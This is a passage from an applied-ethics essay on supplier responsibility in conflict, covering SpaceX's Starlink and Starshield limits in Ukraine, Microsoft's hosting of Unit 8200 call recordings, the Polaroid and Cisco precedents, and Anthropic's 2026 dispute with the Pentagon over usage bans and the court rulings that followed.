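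SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error in it. At the time, Ukrainian officials had attributed the outages to troops advancing so quickly that they entered areas SpaceX had "geofenced", or closed off, to stop Russia from using the service (Bajak, 2023, *President Zelenskyy calls out SpaceX chief*). Reuters's three sources contradict this, saying coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia. Musk probably did give the order, because three insiders who agree are better evidence than a denial without details. But all three are anonymous, only one was sure of the date (September 30), and they could only say what they believed his reason was.

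### Drone control and the Pentagon's contract

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine's military from controlling drones through Starlink (Roulette 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She would not say what it had done. Fedorov said the terminals were working normally, and by 2025 some Ukrainian attack drones carried Starlink antennas, so the limits can't have been complete.

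In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay SpaceX for coverage in Ukraine. The research firm Quilty Space valued the agreement at $537 million. Nobody has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX promised to avoid further shutdowns.

### The speed limits of 2026

The next dispute concerned Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX built for governments. Ukraine uses it to steer interceptor drones, which ram incoming Russian drones, and to strike depots and command posts far behind the front. Overnight into October 14, 2026, Starshield terminals began without warning to lose their connection when they moved fast, according to *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Interceptors lost the link above 161 km/h, but the Russian jet drones they were chasing flew at about 400 km/h.

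Musk said the US government owns Starshield and decides any limits on it. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, cites three officials who said the order to limit Starshield came from the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request.

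Musk admitted to restricting Starlink's civilian service. Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reports that he accused Ukraine's military of using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and said that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, replied that old restrictions on Starlink already made such strikes impossible.

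On October 24 Zelenskyy announced that both services were back to the speeds Ukraine needed. By mid-November Ukrainians were complaining again. One official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of a new cap, while SpaceX insisted that nothing had changed (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in early December Zelenskyy was still blaming a cap over occupied territory for letting jet drones escape. He also said that Starshield had worked normally at speed when Ukraine tested it elsewhere in Europe. If so, a general fault in the equipment is unlikely, but the tests can't show who set the limit.

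### Fear of escalation and a service meant for civilians

Musk's main reason for refusing the Crimean request was that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation", as *Fact Check*, an engineering.com article, quotes him. SpaceX would have contributed to an act of war, but complicity requires a wrong, and a country does not obviously do wrong by sinking its invader's warships. Escalation is the better argument, because even a lawful and justified attack could have provoked a nuclear strike.

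Even a small chance of that could justify a refusal. Suppose the attack had a 1% chance of provoking a strike that would kill 100,000 people. Refusing would then save 1,000 lives on average. But the ships would survive, and might kill many people with their missiles. Ukraine might also attack them by some other means, and Russia might learn that nuclear threats work and make more of them. Nobody could put reliable numbers on all this in an evening. Musk was not alone in his fear, since Reuters found that some senior American officials shared it, but Reuters does not report that any of them asked him to cut the service. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the question of how far a company should leave such judgments to elected governments.)

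SpaceX's other reason is that Starlink is a civilian product. Shotwell said that it "was never intended to be weaponized", though she understood why the Ukrainians, who were fighting for their country, had used Starlink that way (Breaking Defense, 2023). SpaceX is entitled to stay out of the arms business, but it has not done so. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) points out that the US Army had been using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets more quickly.

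The rule is also unclear. Musk says the commercial service is for "civilian or defensive use", but under its published terms it is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry", according to *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026). An interceptor drone that protects a power station meets Musk's standard but not the published one. Musk's standard is itself unclear about a drone that destroys a rocket launcher aimed at the same power station, because the drone attacks for a defensive purpose.

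Zelenskyy's aide Mykhailo Podolyak objected to the limits in 2023, saying that SpaceX had to choose between Ukraine's right to freedom and Russia's supposed right to kill and seize territory. That is too simple, because a company can decline to take part in a war without supporting the invader. But SpaceX was already taking part, and once one side has built its communications on a company's network, switching the network off helps the other side, whatever the company intends.

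### Declining, restricting and withdrawing

When a company declines to supply a new customer, the customer is usually no worse off than before it asked. If Musk had ignored Fedorov's message in 2022, Ukraine would have lost a chance of help, but nothing it had planned around. A company might still have a duty to help if it had the only means of rescue. Otherwise, suppliers are free to choose their customers, and a satellite company does not need a very good reason to stay out of a war.

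Refusing an existing customer a new use is harder to justify, because the supplier already knows something of the customer's needs. By Musk's account, this is what he did in Crimea. Ukraine kept all the coverage it had, and SpaceX had not promised more. But if the Ukrainians planned an attack believing that coverage reached Sevastopol, SpaceX should have told them where it stopped. It had good reason not to publish a map that Russia could read, but it could have given one to Kyiv privately.

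A supplier needs the strongest justification for withdrawing something a customer depends on, because the customer may have taken risks they would have avoided if the supplier had refused at the start. If Reuters is right about Kherson, SpaceX put Ukrainian soldiers in this position. They had advanced on the assumption that they could talk to their artillery, and they found out that they couldn't when they were already near the enemy.

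Shotwell's limits on drones fall between refusing a new use and withdrawing an existing one. They restricted something Ukraine was already doing, but she said no agreement had covered it. A customer can't create a right to a service just by using it in ways the supplier never approved. However, the army's use of Starlink in combat was common knowledge long before she spoke. A supplier that knows about an unapproved use and says nothing for months gives the customer some reason to rely on it.

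It also matters who pays for the service. Poland bought about 25,000 of Ukraine's terminals, roughly half the total, and pays for their subscriptions. A donor is usually entitled to stop giving, but a company needs a much stronger reason than a change of mind to cut off a terminal that someone else has paid for.

Not every AI provider could do what SpaceX reportedly did at Kherson. Anthropic can't shut down its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, whereas OpenAI could block a use in the middle of an operation, if it has described its arrangement accurately. That control helps OpenAI prevent abuses, but a mistaken block could lead to deaths, for example if it affected a system that warns a town of incoming missiles.

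### Dependence and the duty to continue

A supplier has a stronger duty to continue a service when its customer depends on it, because stopping would do more harm. An army that used Starlink only for soldiers' calls home could keep fighting without it, but Ukraine's could not. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

The lack of another supplier has a similar effect. Bajak wrote in 2023 that Ukraine had no viable alternative to Starlink, and an industry analyst told Reuters much the same two years later. Starlink then had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, and its closest rival, OneWeb, had about 650. If several companies could restore a lost connection by the evening, the customer would lose an afternoon, and any of them could put things right. If only one company can, the customer bears the whole loss and has nobody else to ask. (How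 often a military customer really can find a substitute is a separate matter.)

The duty to continue a service doesn't have to last for ever or require the supplier to work for free. A supplier that wants to stop can give notice, help the customer find a replacement, or ask somebody else to pay. If helping once meant having to help for ever, companies would be wise never to start. SpaceX sent terminals when Ukraine needed them most, and Musk said it was on course to spend $100 million on Ukraine by the end of 2022. He had a fair point when he complained in October 2022 that SpaceX could not fund the service indefinitely, and the Pentagon's contract eventually met at least part of it. But that concern would not justify cutting the connection during an offensive.

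Dependence also doesn't oblige a supplier to help with wrongs. If an army used Starlink to shell villages, its reliance on the service would not justify SpaceX in continuing it unchanged. But SpaceX should then cut off as little as it can, because innocent users such as hospitals are on the same network. The speed cap of 2026 did poorly by this standard, whoever ordered it. Under the cap, slow drones could still bomb depots, though they were easier to shoot down, but interceptors could not catch the fastest Russian drones. James Westlake of the Ukrainian intelligence firm Molfar told Cook that the cap mainly impaired Ukraine's ability to protect civilians (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

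### Responsibility for harm one fails to prevent

Suppose SpaceX's limits on Starlink save a Russian ship from being sunk at Sevastopol, and the ship later fires a missile into a block of flats. The Russian navy is to blame for the deaths, but some people would say SpaceX shares responsibility because it could have prevented them. The argument relies on a principle that is hard to reject in simple cases. Someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond when he could pull her out by getting his shoes wet is partly responsible for her death, even if somebody else pushed her in. A company that refuses to save many lives when it could do so with little sacrifice seems to be in the same position.

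The usual reply is that failing to help is less serious than helping someone do wrong. If one company guides missiles that kill ten people, and another refuses to sell a warning system that would have saved ten, most people would think the first is much worse. It took part in the killing and could have avoided doing so by doing nothing, while the second only left things as they were. A company also fails to prevent far more harms than it helps to cause. If both kinds of harm counted equally, every satellite operator would share the blame for every battle it could have influenced but didn't.

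This reply shows only that failing to help is usually less bad than contributing to harm. It can still be wrong, and sometimes it is worse. Refusing to provide a warning system that would save ten thousand people, for fear of bad publicity, is worse than making a small contribution to a minor fraud. In the Crimea case, SpaceX's responsibility depends on whether its fear of nuclear war was reasonable. If it was, SpaceX was more like a man who stays out of the pond because he has good reason to think the water is electrified.

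The reply is also weaker for withdrawals, because a company may become complicit in a war by pulling out of it. A watchman who unlocks a gate for burglars has helped them, even if he steals nothing himself. A company that cuts off an army's communications in the middle of an advance may likewise help the invader hold a town. If SpaceX cut service around Kherson knowing it would have this effect, it meets Lepora and Goodin's low threshold for complicity, assuming the occupation was wrong. It may not deserve much blame, since it shared none of Russia's aims and may have been trying to prevent something far worse.

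The events of 2026 may be a more ordinary case of complicity. If the White House slowed Starshield to punish Ukraine for bombing refineries, and Ukrainians died because interceptors could not reach the drones, then the White House was the principal wrongdoer. If SpaceX carried out the order, it was the helper. Musk's statement that the government decides such limits would then explain who gave the order, but it would not excuse SpaceX for obeying it.

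## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft says it did not know that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. SpaceX could hardly say the same about the Ukrainian army's use of Starlink in combat. How much Microsoft is to blame depends largely on whether its claim is true and, if so, whether it should have known.

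### The archive of phone calls

Israel controls the telecommunications networks that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank use, so it has long been able to intercept their calls. Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, wanted to keep everyone else's calls too. Late that year he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then designed a separate, specially secured area for it within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the system began operating in 2022. Officers described the project's intended scale as "a million calls an hour".

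The public learned of the project on August 6, 2025, from The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which reported a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters obtained leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to units other than 8200. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives a lower figure, up to 8,000 terabytes, for the data stored there before the unit moved it.

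Three sources from the unit said that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Before striking someone in a crowded area, officers would go through the calls of people nearby. In the West Bank, one source said, officers searched the archive for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources also said that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

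A state may listen to the calls of someone it has reason to think is planning a stabbing. Recording millions of people's calls in case some prove useful is much harder to justify, and using the recordings as a pretext for arrests is wrong. The reporting relies on anonymous sources. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, but this is hard to believe because Microsoft openly sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry and later confirmed part of the reporting.

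### Two reviews and a partial shutdown

Some Microsoft staff had been objecting to its Israeli military contracts for at least a year. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*, reported that the company fired two members of the employee group No Azure for Apartheid after an unauthorised lunchtime vigil. A staff petition collected 1,527 signatures, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*.

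The press also gave Microsoft early warnings. In *Microsoft deepened ties with Israeli military to provide tech support*, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported that the military's use of Azure surged during the heaviest bombing of Gaza, and described deals worth at least $10 million for technical support. According to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, the Associated Press then reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

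Microsoft reviewed its relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense and hired an outside firm to help. In a statement on May 15, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

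But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own cloud. Nine days after the August reports, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and police arrested seven of them, according to CTech. Two of the seven were employees, and Microsoft dismissed them for what it called a break-in. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel* reported that the company also dismissed two others who had protested on its premises.

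In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff on September 25 that the company had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Abraham (2025) wrote that no other major American technology company was known to have revoked the Israeli army's access to a product since the war began.

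Microsoft continued to supply Israel's defense ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, and to help defend Israel's networks against attack. The group No Azure for Apartheid complained that the company had disabled only a small part of what it sold to a single unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

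An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. Microsoft cut off access seven weeks after the story, when the archive had probably already been moved, so the shutdown may have stopped Microsoft from contributing further without doing much for the people in the recordings.

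In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Israeli media linked the departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics. The digital rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had still not said exactly which services it had suspended or whether the departure was connected to the inquiry.

The inquiry ended in June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports no new findings of fact, but in it the company promises to vet national security contracts more carefully before signing them, review how customers' projects change, and reexamine how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. Staff can also report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish.

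### Knowing, suspecting and failing to ask

A supplier has *actual knowledge* of a wrong if it believes, on good evidence, that its customer is committing it. It is *wilfully ignorant* if it suspects the wrong and avoids finding out, usually to keep the customer. It is *negligently ignorant* if it doesn't realise the wrong is happening, but a reasonably careful supplier in its position would have found out. Lepora and Goodin's formula allows for blame in all three cases because it includes what a helper could and should have known.

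American law sometimes treats wilful ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this applies only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents without mentioning that it was a copy.

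Wilful ignorance can be as morally bad as knowledge. Suppose a landlord hears screams from a cellar he rents out and decides not to look. If he would have kept the tenant even after finding a prisoner there, he is no better than a landlord who knows. If he would have called the police, he is only a little better, because he stayed upstairs to avoid having to call them. Negligence is usually less bad, since the negligent person hasn't chosen to ignore a danger they suspect, but it gets worse as the signs become clearer and checking becomes easier.

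Some people at Microsoft seem to have known more than others. In the company's records of the 2021 meeting, Sariel refers to "sensitive workloads" and not to phone calls. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained, and nothing published so far shows that he knew. But The Guardian found documents suggesting that Microsoft's engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some of its staff in Israel, including veterans of the unit, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve.

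It is unclear whether this means Microsoft itself knew. Collins and de Haan adopt an account of group agents on which a company's beliefs depend on what its procedures lead it to act on, so the company does not yet believe a fact that a few employees keep to themselves. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. The inquiry examined whether those employees' support for the military had conflicted with their duties to the company.

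If they did hide what they knew, headquarters has a better excuse, but not a complete one. Microsoft let former members and current reservists of the unit help manage the unit's projects. Such people may be the best at the job, but they are a poor choice as the company's only source of information about the customer's conduct.

The evidence for wilful ignorance at headquarters is weak. Microsoft told engineers not to mention Unit 8200 by name, but secrecy is normal in work for an intelligence agency and doesn't show that anyone was avoiding the truth. An executive who suspected mass surveillance and chose not to ask would be wilfully ignorant, but none is known to have done so.

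Negligence is much easier to establish. Unit 8200's job is to intercept communications, and it told Microsoft that it planned to move as much as 70% of its data to Azure. Someone at Microsoft should have asked whose communications these were. In 2022, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft may never have seen that warning, but its lawyers could have seen the same risk by reading those laws.

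The amount of storage also suggested that the unit was not recording only a limited set of suspects. At The Guardian's rate of conversion, 8,000 terabytes is about 140 million hours of audio. If the unit had been recording only 50,000 suspects, that would be 2,800 hours each, or nearly four months of nonstop talking. Microsoft couldn't tell from the volume alone that the data was audio, but its engineers already knew some of it was.

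How much a supplier has to check on a customer depends on how likely a serious wrong is and how much effort the check would take. Microsoft can't investigate all its customers, and it doesn't need to investigate a bakery that keeps its payroll on Azure. But when the customer is an intelligence agency that watches a population under military occupation, the risk is high enough that the supplier should ask about the purpose before it signs, and ask again when the work grows or changes. A credible report of abuse calls for a closer check. Once the Associated Press had tied particular subscriptions to Unit 8200, Microsoft's first review should have started with those subscriptions.

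### Customer privacy as an excuse

Microsoft's main explanation for not knowing is that it doesn't look at its customers' data. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files during the second review or the follow-up. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which relied partly on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

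These commitments are worth keeping. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers store their files on Azure, and few would do so if Microsoft opened files whenever someone made an accusation. A government that wanted to find a journalist's sources could easily arrange an accusation. In this case, inspection would also have meant Microsoft's staff or lawyers listening to Palestinians' private calls after Unit 8200 had already done so.

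Privacy can't explain why Microsoft's first review missed what the second one found. Microsoft found the evidence without opening the customer's files, using its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and it could have searched the records that already existed in May. A better explanation is that Microsoft was looking for the wrong thing in the first review. It was responding to reports that the military was using its technology to target civilians or cause harm, and a search for evidence of targeting could easily pass over a very large storage bill. Microsoft still announced that it had no evidence of any breach of its terms, but that is reassuring only if it had looked for breaches of those terms.

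A supplier that has promised not to read a customer's files can still ask how the customer uses its services. In September 2025 Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft could have asked for the same thing in 2021, before building anything. It could also have required regular written assurances, or checks by an independent auditor with an Israeli security clearance. The customer might have lied or refused, but a refusal would have given Microsoft some reason for concern.

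Microsoft bases both its ban on mass surveillance and its promise not to read customers' data on privacy as a fundamental right. But the promise protected only the privacy of the ministry, which had agreed to Microsoft's terms, and not that of the people whose calls the ministry stored without their agreement. A supplier that makes it harder for itself to discover abuses, even for good reasons, should therefore take more care over the checks it can still make.

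AI providers that promise not to keep or read prompts are in a similar position. They can still see how many requests a customer sends and which services it pays for. If a small police force suddenly starts transcribing a million hours of speech a month, the provider should ask why, even if it hasn't read any of the transcripts. But if the model runs on the customer's own machines, the provider may not even have usage-based bills to check, and it has to do most of its checking before the sale.

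### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what a company should do about abuses connected with its business. They are not binding law, but Microsoft says that its human rights programme is aligned with them. They expect every company to look for the harms it may be involved in, a process called *due diligence*. What it should do next depends on how it is involved:

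| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A provider hands its own users' private messages to a blackmailer. | Stop, and provide a remedy. |
| Contributing to harm | A provider tunes a model for a police force that it should know will jail peaceful demonstrators. | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy. |
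| Being directly linked to harm | The police buy an ordinary subscription through a reseller and misuse it, despite the provider's reasonable checks. | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails. |

A company that is only linked to a harm doesn't have to provide a remedy, and may not be to blame, but it still has to act. In deciding whether to end the business relationship, it should consider how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to its business, and whether ending it would itself hurt people.

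John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, wrote in 2017 about banks that lend to abusive companies. He described a continuum between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. A company's position depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. So failing to ask questions isn't enough to keep a company in the milder category of being linked.

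If the reports are right, Unit 8200 caused the harm, and Microsoft is better described as contributing to it than as only directly linked to it. Microsoft says that the unit was simply a customer and that the company did not build or consult on a surveillance system. "Directly linked" would fit if Microsoft had only rented out ordinary storage, with reasonable checks. But its engineers worked with the unit daily to build an area to the unit's own security standards, the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own servers were too small for a whole population's calls, and Microsoft failed to ask questions it should have asked.

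Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups used the same word. They asked Microsoft to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Microsoft's final summary uses all the terms to describe its general policy, but doesn't apply any of them to Unit 8200. If Microsoft did contribute, the Principles call for it to help provide a remedy, but none of the reforms it announced offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded.

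The Principles don't require Microsoft to drop the ministry altogether. Protecting a country's networks from attack can protect its hospitals and power stations, and ending that help could hurt people who have nothing to do with the surveillance. A harder case arose in December 2026, when two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work or see a doctor. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports their allegation that Microsoft's Dutch servers support the app, including its biometric tracking. If that is right, Microsoft may be contributing to the control of Palestinians' movements. But switching the app off suddenly could stop a patient from reaching a hospital, so Microsoft would do better to press for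 the tracking to be removed first, and to give notice if it has to leave.

### Polaroid in South Africa

Polaroid, the American instant-camera maker, had tried to keep its products from an abusive government half a century earlier. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, which the police used to control where they lived and worked. In 1970, two of Polaroid's Black employees in Massachusetts, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the company's equipment was producing photographs for the passbooks. They began campaigning for Polaroid to leave South Africa.

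Polaroid chose to stay in South Africa under certain conditions. In January 1971 it announced that it would stop all sales to the South African government, while its local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would keep selling to other customers and would improve the pay and training of its Black workers. This experiment, as the company called it, ended in November 1977, after *The Boston Globe* used evidence from a former Frank & Hirsch employee to report that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government. Polaroid then stopped selling to Frank & Hirsch and left the country.

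Like Microsoft, Polaroid had a rule against the abuse and learned from outsiders that its customer had broken it. Polaroid had more of an excuse for not noticing, because a box of film looks the same whoever buys it and the distributor had every reason to hide the sales. Microsoft ran the data centre itself and billed the ministry for what it used. Polaroid was still careless if it spent almost seven years taking the word of a distributor that profited from the forbidden sales. An AI provider that sells through an intermediary has the same problem, and should at least have the right to inspect the intermediary's customer records.

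Polaroid also went further when it found out, giving up the whole South African market, whereas Microsoft disabled some services and kept the customer. Leaving was the natural response for Polaroid, because it sold there through only one firm and could no longer trust it. Microsoft could switch off the services it objected to without leaving altogether. But because the ministry has broken the terms once, Microsoft has reason to check the services that remain.

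### Cisco and the limits of the law

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China's government outlawed in 1999, accuse the network equipment company Cisco of setting out to build a tool of repression, something neither Polaroid nor Microsoft did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor describes their allegations in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They allege that Cisco helped design the Golden Shield, a system for finding Falun Gong members through their internet use, that it promoted its products in brochures as useful for the campaign against the movement, and that it called members "viruses" in internal files. They also allege that Chinese officials used information from the system while torturing some of the people who sued.

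If all this is true, Cisco is far more to blame than Microsoft, because it knew what the system was for, tailored it accordingly and at least claimed to share that purpose. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. No court has tested the allegations. Judges assumed they were true only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

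On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court decided that it could not. Most of the plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute, because that is a job for Congress and such cases can interfere with foreign policy. The majority left in place the few claims that lawyers in 1789 would have recognised, such as those over piracy and attacks on ambassadors.

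One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that "subjects" covers those who cause the torture but not those who merely help. Only Sotomayor disagreed on this point.

The majority based its decision on who may make law and what the words of a statute mean. It did not find that Cisco had behaved acceptably, and it recognised that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts". Judges have to consider these legal questions because they can force a company to pay, and because a ruling against Cisco would also have required a finding that Chinese officials broke international law. Someone deciding only whether Cisco deserves blame, or whether to work there, doesn't need authority from Congress, but does need to be fair about the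 evidence, which remains untested.

The Cisco ruling may help other companies too. A jury had found the military contractor CACI liable over the abuse of three Iraqi men at the Abu Ghraib prison. In July 2026, CACI (2026) asked an appeals court to throw out the judgment, arguing that under the ruling the trial court never had jurisdiction. If CACI wins on that ground, it will owe the men nothing under the judgment, but the win won't show that it treated them any better than the jury found.

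Other laws may still apply to a supplier without proof of complicity. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's handling of the Palestinian recordings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The council alleges that the processing facilitated war crimes, but the regulator could find that Microsoft broke data protection rules without deciding whether the company shares the blame for any airstrike.

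## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service after outsiders exposed an abuse, whereas Anthropic tried to rule out two kinds of abuse in advance and the Pentagon ended its business with the company. The dispute was mostly about what the Pentagon might do in future, so settling it depends on how good Anthropic's reasons were and who should decide how a military uses a model, rather than on what the Pentagon had done.

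### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon had always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks people to kill and attacks them without a human decision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk at the time, and government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

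In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. From December to March, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January, during these talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be written into every Pentagon AI contract.

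Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. These threats were inconsistent, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

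Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

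Hegseth made the label official on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

One law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive military system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Anthropic's designation under that law in March and struck it down on August 27. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government should have given it a chance to respond first. She also held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In a memorandum, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press",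 and the government punished the company a day after Amodei's statement. Lin also struck down the wider ban on Anthropic's business with agencies and contractors.

The other law, from 2018, is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under it. In April that court refused to suspend the label while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys vital technology during a war.

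On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought the word should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

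The two rulings apply different definitions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

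On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain much of its Pentagon work. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic was morally right to refuse. Lin held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't punish Anthropic for its criticism. A company that refused for a silly reason could have won on the same ground. The D.C. Circuit said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but treated them as irrelevant, though they do matter to whether the company deserves praise or blame.

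### Unreliable, or wrong even if reliable

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for keeping its bans. The first was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the banned uses. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He thought Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

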